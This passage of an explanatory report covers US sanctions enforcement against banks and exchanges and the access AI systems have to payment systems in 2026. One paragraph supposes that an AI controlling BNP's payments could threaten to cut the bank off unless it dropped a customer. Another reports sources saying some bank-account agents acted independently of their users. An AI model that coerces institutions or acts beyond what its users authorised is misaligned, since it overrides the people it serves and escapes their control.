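A foreign bank can break American sanctions without having an office in the United States. Suppose the Istanbul bank knows that OFAC has listed the importer but still wants to get the importer's payment through New York.

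1. The Istanbul bank replaces the importer's name in the message with its own. Bankers call this *wire stripping*.
2. Bank A checks the message, finds no listed name and sends the $5 million to Bank B.
3. Bank A has now moved blocked property, which is a violation even though it was deceived.
4. The Istanbul bank is liable for causing Bank A's violation.

Congress amended IEEPA in 2007 to make causing a sanctions violation an offense. OFAC's regulations, such as *§ 526.701* (CustomsMobile), apply civil penalties to anyone who "causes a violation", including ordinary companies. British American Tobacco, based in London, agreed to pay OFAC $508.6 million in 2023 for conspiring to move about $250 million from North Korean sales through the American financial system, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2023). In 2021 an Indonesian maker of cigarette paper, PT Bukit Muria Jaya, paid about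 $1 million because customers had paid for North Korean orders in dollars.

Critics say the US uses dollar payments as an excuse to impose its foreign policy on trade between foreigners. A payment may pass through New York in seconds, and the exporter may not know it went there. Supporters reply that the foreign company chose to use an American bank and made it break the law. This reply is convincing when the company hid a name, but weaker when an exporter simply accepted dollars from a customer.

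In 2020 a federal appeals court in New York reviewed the conviction of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, an executive at Turkey's Halkbank. It held that IEEPA does not make it a crime to avoid having secondary sanctions imposed in the future. The court upheld the conviction anyway because the scheme had also made American banks process payments for Iran. If no payments had passed through the United States, the government might have had to rely on blocking the bank or closing its American accounts instead of prosecuting.

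### BNP Paribas

In the largest sanctions prosecution, BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, agreed on 30 June 2014 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act. It admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Most of the money was for Sudan, whose government the United States had sanctioned over terrorism and human rights abuses.

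BNP used two main methods. Employees left the names of sanctioned clients out of payment messages, and the Geneva office used *satellite banks*, small banks in other countries that held accounts with it. A Sudanese bank transferred dollars to a satellite bank on BNP's books in Geneva, so that transfer did not pass through New York. The satellite bank then sent a separate payment through New York in its own name. The two transfers were sometimes a day or more apart, which made them harder to connect. Compliance staff warned that the arrangement evaded the embargo, but managers continued it because the business was profitable and they considered the clients important.

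BNP forfeited $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine, for a total of about $8.97 billion. Federal and state agencies shared the money. The total covered BNP's settlement with OFAC, which was for about $963 million. The forfeiture was based on the value of the illegal payments, which was much larger than BNP's profit on them.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which licensed BNP's New York branch, added other restrictions. For all of 2015, BNP could not use the branch to clear dollars for certain businesses, mainly its oil, gas and commodity finance in Geneva, Paris and Singapore. For two years, it could not take on new dollar clearing for unaffiliated banks in New York and London. Thirteen employees had to leave or had already left, and the Justice Department did not prosecute any of them.

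### Why losing access can be worse than a fine

The penalty pushed BNP to a loss of €4.3 billion in one quarter, yet the bank kept its dividend unchanged. Losing its license could have done much more damage. BNP's revenue in 2013 was almost €39 billion. If a tenth of that had depended on clearing dollars, losing the business would have cost about €3.9 billion a year and exceeded the penalty in less than two years. Customers who needed dollars might also have taken their loans and deposits elsewhere.

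Investors seemed to share this view in August 2012, when the same New York regulator threatened to revoke the license of Standard Chartered, a British bank it accused of hiding Iranian payments. The bank's shares fell about 16 percent in a day. Eight days after the threat, the bank settled with the regulator for $340 million, a small fraction of the market value it had lost.

The regulator probably could not have carried out such a threat against BNP without hurting many innocent borrowers. It chose milder restrictions. BNP arranged for another bank to clear the affected payments and said it expected no material effect on the clients involved. So the threat works best against a bank that can't be sure how far the regulator will go, and is less believable against the very largest banks.

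An AI system that controlled BNP's dollar payments could similarly threaten to cut the bank's connection to New York unless it dropped a customer, and could carry out the threat faster. But a bank that gives in to a regulator gets a signed agreement that protects it from further action over the same conduct. BNP would probably treat an AI's demand as extortion and report it to the police.

### Halkbank

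Halkbank is majority-owned by the Turkish government and has no American branch, so New York could not threaten to revoke its license. In October 2019 federal prosecutors charged it with bank fraud, money laundering and conspiring to violate IEEPA. They alleged that it had helped Iran move about $20 billion of restricted oil and gas revenue through front companies that bought gold or pretended to sell food to Iran, and that about $1 billion had passed through the United States. The bank denied the charges.

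Halkbank argued that American courts could not try a company owned by a foreign state. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the law the bank relied on most, covers only civil cases. It sent the case back to the appeals court in New York to decide whether older, judge-made rules of immunity protected the bank. That court ruled in 2024 that they didn't, because the charges concerned commercial activity. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2025, which cleared the way for a trial.

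Halkbank never went to trial. On 9 March 2026, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement that banned the bank from transactions benefiting Iran and required it to hire a monitor. The agreement involved no payment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026), and Christensen (2026) reports that the bank did not admit guilt. The Justice Department justified the deal partly by citing Turkey's help in negotiating the October 2025 ceasefire in Gaza, according to Banking Dive.

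Two days later, Judge Richard Berman asked the department to explain itself. He raised American terrorism victims' objection that the bank would pay nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026). But judges have little power to demand tougher terms. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington overruled a judge who had rejected as too lenient an agreement with Fokker, a Dutch aircraft services company accused of dealing with Iran.

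The monitor, Ernst & Young, found no noncompliance, and Berman dismissed the case on 17 June (Reuters, *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey's Halkbank after Trump deal*, 2026). Prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again. Halkbank's shares rose as much as 8.4 percent that day, and its chief executive expected better access to foreign funding (Middle East Online, *Halkbank cleared as US judge dismisses landmark Iran sanctions case*).

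The government won the argument over immunity but then dropped the case for diplomatic reasons. This may have been worthwhile if it helped free hostages or maintain the ceasefire, but other state-owned banks may now expect their governments to bargain on their behalf. Halkbank was accused of moving $20 billion for Iran and paid nothing, although Loyal Bank, which is much smaller, paid $2 million. Atilla, a deputy general manager at Halkbank, had already served a prison sentence for his part in the scheme.

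### Binance

Prosecutors have also used sanctions law against a cryptocurrency exchange, which matches trades instead of sending bank payments. Binance, the world's largest, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to violating IEEPA and to money laundering offenses, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

Binance's software matched cryptocurrency buyers and sellers regardless of where they were, so an American could unknowingly trade with someone in Iran. In such a trade, the American violated US sanctions and Binance caused the violation. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2023) counts 1,667,153 apparent violations between 2017 and 2022. Binance could have blocked these matches, because it knew that it had both American users and users in sanctioned countries.

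OFAC's share of the Binance settlement was $968.6 million, though payments to other agencies satisfied most of it, according to the notes in *OFAC enforcement release binance holdings ltd*. Binance also had to accept an independent monitor for five years, whereas Halkbank's case was dismissed about three months after its agreement. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to an anti-money-laundering compliance offense and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

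### Changing priorities since 2025

In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded a task force that pursued Russian oligarchs' assets and a National Security Division unit that handled corporate cases. It made the "total elimination" of drug cartels a priority and reassigned prosecutors to that work, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Companies that pay cartels have since had more reason to fear prosecution, especially because the government now classifies several cartels as terrorist organizations.

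The department still pursues sanctions cases against companies. It added corporate sanctions offenses to a program that pays whistleblowers, according to Paul, Weiss. Holland & Knight describes sanctions as a notable exception to the second Trump administration's general retreat from regulatory enforcement. Prosecutors also still pursue individuals. Willkie reported in October 2026 that a former bank chief had received nine years in prison for fraud and sanctions evasion. A directive issued that month for the department's new Fraud Division lists trade schemes such as tariff evasion among its four priorities, according to Baker McKenzie.

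But the amounts are lower than before. Paul, Weiss counts about $940 million in federal and state penalties and seizures in 2025 for sanctions and money laundering violations combined. In 2024, TD Bank alone agreed to pay about $3 billion for money laundering failures. One year is weak evidence of a trend, since a single large settlement could reverse it. The Halkbank and Zhao cases are better evidence of a change, because the administration chose leniency in both after prosecutors had done most of the work.

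### Did the penalties change banks' behavior?

The best evidence that large penalties work is the apparent decline of wire stripping at major European banks, several of which paid large sums for it between 2009 and 2015. Société Générale, UniCredit and Standard Chartered each paid more than $1 billion in 2018 or 2019, but mostly for conduct that had ended by 2014. The biggest penalties since then have been against companies outside banking. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* attributes the record penalty total for 2023 largely to Binance and British American Tobacco.

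BNP also created a compliance department in New York to oversee the whole group, and decided that all its dollar payments would eventually pass through its New York branch. These changes gave American authorities a better view of the bank's business after it had hidden payments from them.

Fear of penalties was probably not the only cause. The European Union imposed its own severe sanctions on Iran in 2012, so European banks had to drop much of their business with Iran anyway. Screening software improved as well. A fall in the number of cases could also mean that banks hide violations better or that prosecutors look for them less.

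Standard Chartered's record is less encouraging, since OFAC found violations that continued until May 2014, well over a year after the bank had settled with American authorities. The Bank of America settlement covers payments as recent as April 2025. Fines may deter a manager from deleting a name, but they can't prevent every error in a vendor's directory. FinCEN's recent allegations against the Emirati branches of Banque Misr and Pakistan's United Bank suggest that the threat of punishment has had less effect on some smaller operations abroad.

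Penalties have probably also added to overcompliance. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Low profits and the cost of money laundering checks contributed to the decline. But a New York bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a small foreign bank's account also has little reason to keep it if one mistake could cost millions.

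## What access to payment systems AI has in 2026

In late 2026, AI systems read, stop and send payments. Most of them operate within one institution or one customer's account, and a person often has to approve the result. There is no public evidence that any AI controls a central clearing system such as CHIPS or Fedwire.

Access comes in four grades, which the table applies to the Turkish importer's $5 million payment.

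| Grade | What the AI can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | See payment data and flag what looks wrong | Warns Bank A that the payment is unusual |
| Holding or releasing | Decide whether a payment stops or continues | Clears the alert on the importer's name |
| Sending | Start a payment or choose its route | Pays Bank B from the Istanbul bank's account |
| Changing the rules | Edit the lists, settings or code behind the system | Raises the score a name needs to trigger an alert |

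An AI system can have one grade of access without the others. A shopping agent, for example, may spend its user's money but can't see other people's accounts. Access to one customer's account gives much less power than access to a bank's systems, and even a large bank handles only part of the payments that pass through CHIPS or Fedwire.

### Reading payments

Much of the AI that reads payments is used to detect fraud. Swift (2024) announced in October that it was rolling out an AI service to help banks detect unusual payments. The following year, Swift and 13 banks tested whether they could detect more fraud by training a model together. They used *federated learning*, in which each bank trains the model on its own records and shares what the model has learned, but not the records. The joint models were twice as effective as those trained at a single bank, according to Plenitude Consulting's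 *Swift & Global Banks Trial AI for Fraud Detection* (2025). But the test used ten million artificial transactions, and real criminals change their methods when banks start catching them.

Payment Expert (2025) reports that Swift has more than 50 uses for AI, ranging from early experiments to live services.

The US Treasury makes about 1.4 billion payments a year, worth $6.9 trillion, through its Bureau of the Fiscal Service, according to Gizmodo's *US Treasury Says AI Tools Prevented $1 Billion of Fraud in 2024*. In fiscal 2024 it prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments, up from $652.7 million the year before (Government Executive, 2024). The Treasury credits $1 billion of this to machine learning that detects check fraud. It describes that $1 billion as recovered, so the software apparently found much of the fraud after the money had gone out.

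### Holding and releasing payments

Card payments are the clearest case of software blocking payments without human review. A shop needs an answer within seconds, so programs at the card network and the customer's bank approve or decline the purchase. Visa says it uses real-time authorization and continuous fraud monitoring on more than 300 billion transactions a year. There seem to be few public measurements of how often these systems are right.

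Banks have more reason to be cautious with sanctions alerts, because releasing a blocked payment can lead to a penalty. SymphonyAI, which sells compliance software, tested AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on these alerts at a large American financial institution. The agents researched the names, dismissed alerts they judged false and sent unclear cases to employees with an explanation. SymphonyAI reports that this cut manual work by 90 percent and that the agents agreed with human investigators in more than 98 percent of cases. According to FinTech Global's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* (2026), fifty agents together handled over 300 alerts an hour, which works out to roughly ten minutes per alert for each agent.

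The 98 percent figure is weak evidence that the agents can catch listed parties. If 99.8 percent of alerts are false, as in the example of the bank screening a million payments, a program that cleared every alert without reading it would agree with a perfect investigator 99.8 percent of the time and miss every listed party. A bank would need to know how many real matches the agents cleared. The test was also a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that any bank routinely lets agents release payments without review.

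Language models are also slow. Allen and Hatfield found that the models detected 11 percent more true matches than the best fuzzy method but took over 10,000 times as long. They propose a *cascade*, in which ordinary software handles the easy cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy. Their test used company names and addresses from ten countries in Europe, North America and Australasia, so the results may not hold for people's names or for names transliterated from Farsi or Chinese.

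BNY, a New York bank that moves $2.5 trillion a day, gives some AI systems access that resembles an employee's. It had over 100 of these "digital employees" in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers, now puts the number at nearly 140. Each has a login and a human supervisor. One of them repairs cross-border payments that have incomplete addresses:

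1. It reads the address, which might say only "York".
2. It uses a mapping service to work out whether this York is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It checks the country code and submits the corrected payment.
4. A person reviews the correction.

Checks that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and the number of open payment investigations has fallen by nearly 80 percent. The person at step 4 still makes the final decision, although someone who sees hundreds of good corrections a day may start to approve corrections out of habit.

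In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms reported that only 2 percent of their AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The share has probably risen since.

### Agents that pay for their users

Consumers can now let an AI agent spend their money. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working on a task after the user closes the app. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). These subscribers can use Dots worldwide, but only those in the United States can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

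OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. When the Dot wants to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
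4. The card network issues a *payment token*, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The Dot pays with the token. Neither the Dot nor the shop sees the real card.

A Dot therefore can't complete a wallet purchase on its own. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over more of the decision, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Its coding agents might also buy computing services on their own within such limits, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

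Other tools restrict an agent by limiting the money it holds. Fortune (2026) describes MoonPay's PayBox, a wallet that the user fills from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. A ChatGPT or Claude agent can then spend the balance at any merchant equipped to deal with agents.

Developers are also writing protocols, or common rules, for these payments. *AgentBank* (2026) describes two, AP2 and x402. AP2 sends the merchant a *mandate*, which records what the user has authorized. x402 lets an agent pay in stablecoins each time it requests something from a website, such as data. An x402 payment needs no card network or bank, though the stablecoin's issuer may still be able to freeze the tokens.

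### Banks lock out the agents

Large banks have been much more restrictive toward AI agents than the card networks. In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, but they still let approved connections read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's agent, dozens of times a week.

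Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major American banks found unauthorized AI agents inside customer accounts. The customers had usually given the agents their passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. Mills's unnamed sources said some agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Many banks can't tell whether a customer asked for what an agent did, so it is hard to know how often agents acted on their own.

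The banks have real security concerns, but they also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. An agent that kept moving a customer's savings to whichever bank paid the most interest would be expensive for a bank that relies on low-interest deposits. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving customers' spare cash.

It is also unclear who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* called this an open question in June. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. Customers who give an agent their bank password may have less protection. The federal Regulation E generally limits customers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but it makes an exception when the customer gave someone else the means of access. *Banks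 are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that customers who share a password could therefore bear the loss. Regulators wrote the exception with people in mind, so courts may have to decide how it applies to software. Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers.

### Changing the code and the lists

The best-documented example of AI changing a payment firm's code also comes from BNY. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that one of BNY's agents looks for weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to fix them and asks a human manager for approval. The bank also limits how much companywide information its agents can see.

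In a February 2026 speech, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, Fed governor Waller said that the Federal Reserve uses AI to build and optimize the systems that support its work. That work includes payments, but his statement doesn't establish that AI writes code for Fedwire.

Sanctions data also determines which payments banks stop. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models help decide whether entries on two watchlists refer to the same person or company. One model makes the decision, another looks for reasons to distrust it, and a person reviews the entries if the models disagree. If both models made the same mistake, the database might merge the records of two different people, and banks that used it could stop an innocent customer's payments.

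Little is publicly known about how much of their code payment firms write with AI, or whether any AI can deploy a change by itself. AI coding tools are so common that AI has probably written some of the software that moves dollars. But an AI that only drafts code needs a person to accept its work, so it has much less control than one that can deploy code itself.

### Does any AI run a central clearing system?

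Swift's fraud service comes closest in reach, but Swift doesn't settle payments. CHIPS has long used an algorithm to match payments between its members, but the algorithm appears to be conventional software with a narrow task.

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada tested a language model as a bank's cash manager in a simulation of a payment system like Fedwire. They told the model the bank's available funds, the payments in its queue and the chance that an urgent payment would arrive. The model usually delayed small payments to keep money in reserve, even when the urgent payment was very unlikely. In more complicated scenarios, its choices stayed sensible but varied between runs. They conclude that early uses should keep people firmly in control. Even if a bank adopted such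 an AI, it would manage only that bank's payments and would not run the settlement system.

Such an AI could exist without public evidence of it, because operators have good security reasons not to publish details of their systems and official lists of AI uses are incomplete. An older version of the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* includes a tool for organizing documents in the division that oversees payment systems, but the inventory covers the Board in Washington, not the regional Reserve Banks that run Fedwire.

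An AI might also gain access without permission. *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls* (June 2026), an audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, found the controls on the department's own payment systems generally adequate but identified weaknesses. A weakness that helps a human intruder could also help an AI, though the audit was not about AI.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

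Regulators worry that many financial firms will rely on the same AI companies. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, warned about this in 2024. In the British survey from the same year, the three AI model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44 percent of all mentions.

Aldasoro and Desai warn that banks using similar models could behave similarly. Suppose twenty banks let the same model manage their cash, and on a bad day it advises all of them to delay payments. Each bank would be waiting for money from the other nineteen, and payments could stall even though the advice was sensible for each bank on its own.

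Banks can reduce this risk by using several models. BNY designed its internal AI platform to work with models from different companies. But BNY would probably find it harder to replace Microsoft than to replace a model, because the platform runs partly on Microsoft's cloud and about half of BNY's employees have licenses for Microsoft's AI assistant.

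## Cases where access and authority came apart

Like an AI with access to payment systems, some people and companies have been able to move or stop other people's money but had no legal power to make anyone help them. In other cases, a government had legal power but could not reach the money or the software. Five episodes between 2012 and 2025 show how much these people, companies and governments could do with only access or only legal power.

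### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

Bangladesh's central bank keeps dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and pays out of that account by sending instructions over SWIFT. In February 2016, thieves broke into the central bank's systems and sent the New York Fed 35 instructions that looked genuine. American prosecutors later charged North Korean programmers with the theft.

| What happened to the money | Payments | Amount |
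|---|---|---|
| The thieves ordered it | 35 | About $951 million |
| The New York Fed held it back | 30 | About $850 million |
| It reached Sri Lanka, and a bank there returned it | 1 | $20 million |
| It reached four accounts in Manila | 4 | $81 million |

The thieves had no authority over the New York Fed, but it treated their orders as if they came from its customer, Bangladesh Bank. An internal document from the bank, cited by Fortune (2016), called this "a major lapse" because the New York Fed cleared the five payments before marking them for review. The New York Fed denied wrongdoing. In June, Fortune (2016) reported that a congressional committee had opened an inquiry into the New York Fed's role.

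Luck seems to have saved much of the $850 million. The Manila accounts were at a branch on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also part of a name on the US sanctions list for Iran. According to Reuters, this match made New York Fed staff look more closely at the payments, although it was a false alarm and sanctions screening is not designed to detect robbery. The Sri Lankan payment failed because bank staff questioned a misspelling in the recipient's name.

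Bangladesh Bank tried to recall the rest. On 8 February it asked the Manila bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), to freeze the money, but that day was a public holiday in the Philippines. Most of the money left the accounts the next day, after the requests had arrived. Much of it went to casinos, which Philippine money laundering law did not yet cover. A bank that sends a recall message can request the money back but can't force the receiving bank to return it.

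A Philippine court awarded Bangladesh about $15 million that investigators had recovered, according to The Daily Star's *Philippine central bank ordered to return recovered money to Bangladesh*. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC and courts convicted RCBC officials, but according to the Bangladeshi news agency BSS, RCBC itself returned only $68,000 in 2016. That left about $66 million missing.

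Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds* (2019) records that Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC and others in a New York federal court in January 2019. The court dismissed the bank's racketeering claims the following year, so the bank sued again in state court. In January 2023 a state judge refused to dismiss the new case. The Business Standard's *Reserve heist* reports that the judge referred to RCBC's "intentional participation" in the theft. But judges normally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so this was probably not a finding that RCBC was guilty.

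In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). Unlike the thieves, the court had legal authority in Bangladesh, but most of RCBC's money was elsewhere, so the court would need help from foreign judges to collect it.

The thieves could send payments for only a few days. Regaining control of a payment system does not reverse payments already made, and the victim was still trying to recover the money more than nine years later.

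### The US Treasury, 2025

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, makes most of the US government's payments. Its share was 87.8 percent, worth $5.46 trillion a year, according to Robinson (2025), in *Affidavit of Vona Robinson*, a sworn statement by the career official who ran the bureau's payment operations. But other agencies decide whom to pay:

1. An agency sends the bureau a file of payments.
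2. The bureau checks the file and reports possible errors or fraud to the agency.
3. An official at the agency *certifies* the file, which gives the bureau legal authorization to pay.
4. The bureau processes the payments and sends them to the Federal Reserve.

In January 2025 Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative that placed small teams inside federal agencies. Two members of the Treasury team had access to the bureau's systems before a court intervened. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes what they could do.

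Thomas Krause, who led the team, had no login, but he could ask bureau employees to open a payment system and show him the data. GAO can't list everything he saw because the systems did not record his viewing under his name. *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025), another sworn statement by a bureau official, says Krause may also have received screenshots.

Marko Elez, a software engineer, could view, copy and print data from three systems. He could also read copies of the source code for two of these systems and a fourth whose data he could not see. *New York v. Trump* (Vargas, 2025), the judge's opinion in the main lawsuit, explains that Elez could edit these copies but not publish changes to the systems that made payments.

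The bureau also mistakenly gave Elez permission to change data in the system agencies use to certify payments. Vargas wrote in February 2025 that the bureau had discovered the error "later", without giving a date. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that staff granted the permission on 31 January and removed it the next day, before Elez first logged in on 5 February. GAO gives the same dates and found no evidence that he changed any data. It traced the error to an access request that people had edited several times, switching it between "read-only" and "read/write".

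### Did DOGE stop any payments?

DOGE staff helped build a process for delaying foreign aid payments, but there is no public evidence that they used their access to block a payment. Trump had ordered a pause in foreign aid on his first day in office. Treasury officials then planned to identify payments that might violate the order and send copies to the State Department. Elez, one of the DOGE staff, helped automate the search.

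Robinson describes what happened to the payments that reached this review. On 7 February, the search flagged four files from a refugee assistance account. That afternoon the State Department decided it had no authority over them, and the bureau paid them the same day. On 10 February the bureau forwarded a payment from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency. The agency's own certifying official then asked the bureau not to process it.

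The one payment that stopped did so because someone with authority over it withdrew the request. Robinson stated that, to the best of her knowledge, the DOGE team's work had not caused the bureau to leave any certified payment unpaid. Her statement covers only the first few weeks, and she made it for the side defending DOGE's access. But she was a career official speaking under penalty of perjury, and the later audits are consistent with her account.

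The administration halted a great deal of foreign aid that winter, mostly by stopping payments before they reached the bureau. On 27 January, the State Department decided to intercept payment files from USAID, the main foreign aid agency, before USAID sent them to the Treasury. David Lebryk, the acting Treasury secretary, had recommended something similar. He doubted that the Treasury could lawfully block a payment once an agency had certified it, according to a source quoted by the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Krause replied that Lebryk could face legal risk himself if he did not cooperate, and Lebryk soon left the department.

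Nineteen states sued on 7 February. The next day, a judge allowed access only for career employees who needed it for their jobs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. Elez had already resigned. On 21 February, Judge Vargas barred the Treasury from giving its DOGE team access to payment systems that held personal or confidential financial data. She refused to stop the team from developing ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the possible exposure of their bank details.

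Vargas then loosened the restrictions, allowing one new DOGE team member to have access in April 2025 and four more in May. Her May order also allowed future members to have access without her approval if they were properly hired Treasury employees, received the usual training and vetting, accepted security restrictions and reported to Treasury officials.

A New York judge dismissed the lawsuit in September 2026. Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* reports that the judge considered the claims about access moot because DOGE had dissolved, and that the states had not alleged that any funding due to them was cancelled. However, GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) reports that DOGE's temporary organization ended on 4 July 2026 but that the wider White House office and the agency teams could have continued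 working.

This case is weaker evidence about stopping payments than about disclosing information, because Elez had mostly read-only access for less than two weeks. He emailed another agency a spreadsheet of names and payment amounts without encrypting it properly or getting approval, and the bureau's security tools did not stop him. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls GAO checked. On 8 February the judge ordered people to destroy their copies, but they could still remember what they had read.

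The inspector general also found that an agency had submitted six groups of international payments twice by mistake, and the bureau's system issued nearly $300,000 in duplicates. The agency took 38 days to recover the money. Recovery is harder when people are trying to hide the money, as they were in the Bangladesh Bank case.

### SWIFT and Iran, 2012 and 2018

SWIFT can disconnect a bank from its messaging network, and has cut off Iranian banks twice. The first time, European law required it. On 15 March 2012, the EU decided to ban financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. The Belgian government confirmed that the decision applied to SWIFT, which disconnected about 30 banks two days later. The following week, the EU passed a regulation that made the ban directly binding.

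The cutoff lasted almost four years. The EU lifted the ban in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran, and SWIFT began reconnecting the Iranian banks so they could send messages again. But most large European banks still avoided Iranian business, and the Iranian banks did not regain most of their former partners. The United States continued to forbid most dealings between Iran and American banks, and European banks had recently seen the penalty against BNP Paribas.

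In 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks without an EU order. Trump had left the nuclear agreement in May, and American sanctions on Iranian banks returned on 5 November. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had warned that SWIFT could itself face sanctions if it served the listed banks. SWIFT then announced the suspension without mentioning American sanctions. It called the step regrettable and said it was acting to protect the stability and integrity of the global financial system.

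The EU opposed the American sanctions and had recently updated a law that forbade European companies to comply with them. SWIFT might have been able to argue that it was exercising its own right to suspend a customer. There is no public record of any penalty against SWIFT.

| | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the cutoff | The United States and the EU | The United States |
| Legal duty under EU law | Yes | No |
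| What SWIFT risked by refusing | Breaking EU law, as well as American sanctions | American sanctions |
| What SWIFT risked by complying | Little | A dispute with the EU |

The comparison suggests that an operator can cut off a bank without a legal order. But SWIFT had a strong reason to act in 2018, since American sanctions could have made it hard for its largest member banks to keep using it. It had been much less willing in 2014, when the pressure was weaker. After campaigns to disconnect banks in Russia and Israel that year, SWIFT said it would not make such decisions unilaterally in response to political pressure.

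France, Germany and Britain founded a company called INSTEX in 2019 to help European firms trade with Iran without moving money between Europe and Iran. It completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Although governments backed INSTEX, companies feared losing their American business if they used it.

SWIFT's 2018 suspension of Iranian banks had no agreed end date. In September 2025, after UN sanctions returned, the EU restored its own sanctions on Iran's central bank and major commercial banks. European law probably now requires SWIFT, once again, to keep many of them disconnected.

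### ICBC Financial Services, 2023

ICBC Financial Services is a New York subsidiary of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. It settles trades in US government bonds for other firms, delivering the bonds and collecting the money. On 8 November 2023, a ransomware attack disabled some of its systems. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment to unlock it.

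BNY, the central settlement bank for Treasury bonds, disconnected the firm from its platform. Other companies also cut their electronic connections to the firm and sent trades elsewhere. They all acted within hours and without a regulator's order, because they feared that a connection to an infected firm might endanger their own systems. This shared fear was enough to coordinate their refusal to deal with the firm, as the law usually does when a company is sanctioned.

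Employees then settled trades by hand, reportedly sending settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick carried by messenger. The firm said it had cleared all the Treasury trades made on the day of the attack and the repo trades (short-term loans secured by bonds) made the next day. While its systems were down, it reportedly owed BNY $9 billion, many times its own capital. Its Chinese parent provided money to cover the debt.

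Failed bond deliveries rose briefly, and some traders partly blamed the attack for weak demand at a government bond auction on 9 November, but the wider market kept working. BNY reportedly would not reconnect the firm until outside experts confirmed that its systems were safe, so the electronic cutoff lasted much longer than the interruption to trading.

The criminals could disable the firm's systems, but they couldn't stop other people from finding a way around the outage. They also didn't choose which companies would disconnect the firm. Those companies wanted to resume business with it as soon as it was safe, whereas a bank that drops a sanctioned customer can't take the customer back until OFAC changes its decision.

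Manual settlement worked for one firm with a rich parent and counterparties that were still operating, but it would be much harder for a whole payment system. CHIPS handles roughly 632,000 payments a day. At five minutes each, they would take about 52,700 hours of work, or roughly 6,600 people on eight-hour shifts, an average of 157 at each of the 42 participants. Large banks could perhaps find that many people in an emergency, but they would also lose the algorithm that offsets payments, so they would need several times as much money to settle the same payments. Banks would probably make the most urgent payments first and delay the rest.

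### Tornado Cash, 2022 to 2025

OFAC had the opposite problem with Tornado Cash, because it could forbid people to use the software but could not turn it off. Tornado Cash runs on the Ethereum blockchain and hides the connection between the sender and recipient of cryptocurrency:

1. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool that contains other people's identical deposits.
2. The user keeps a secret code linked to the deposit.
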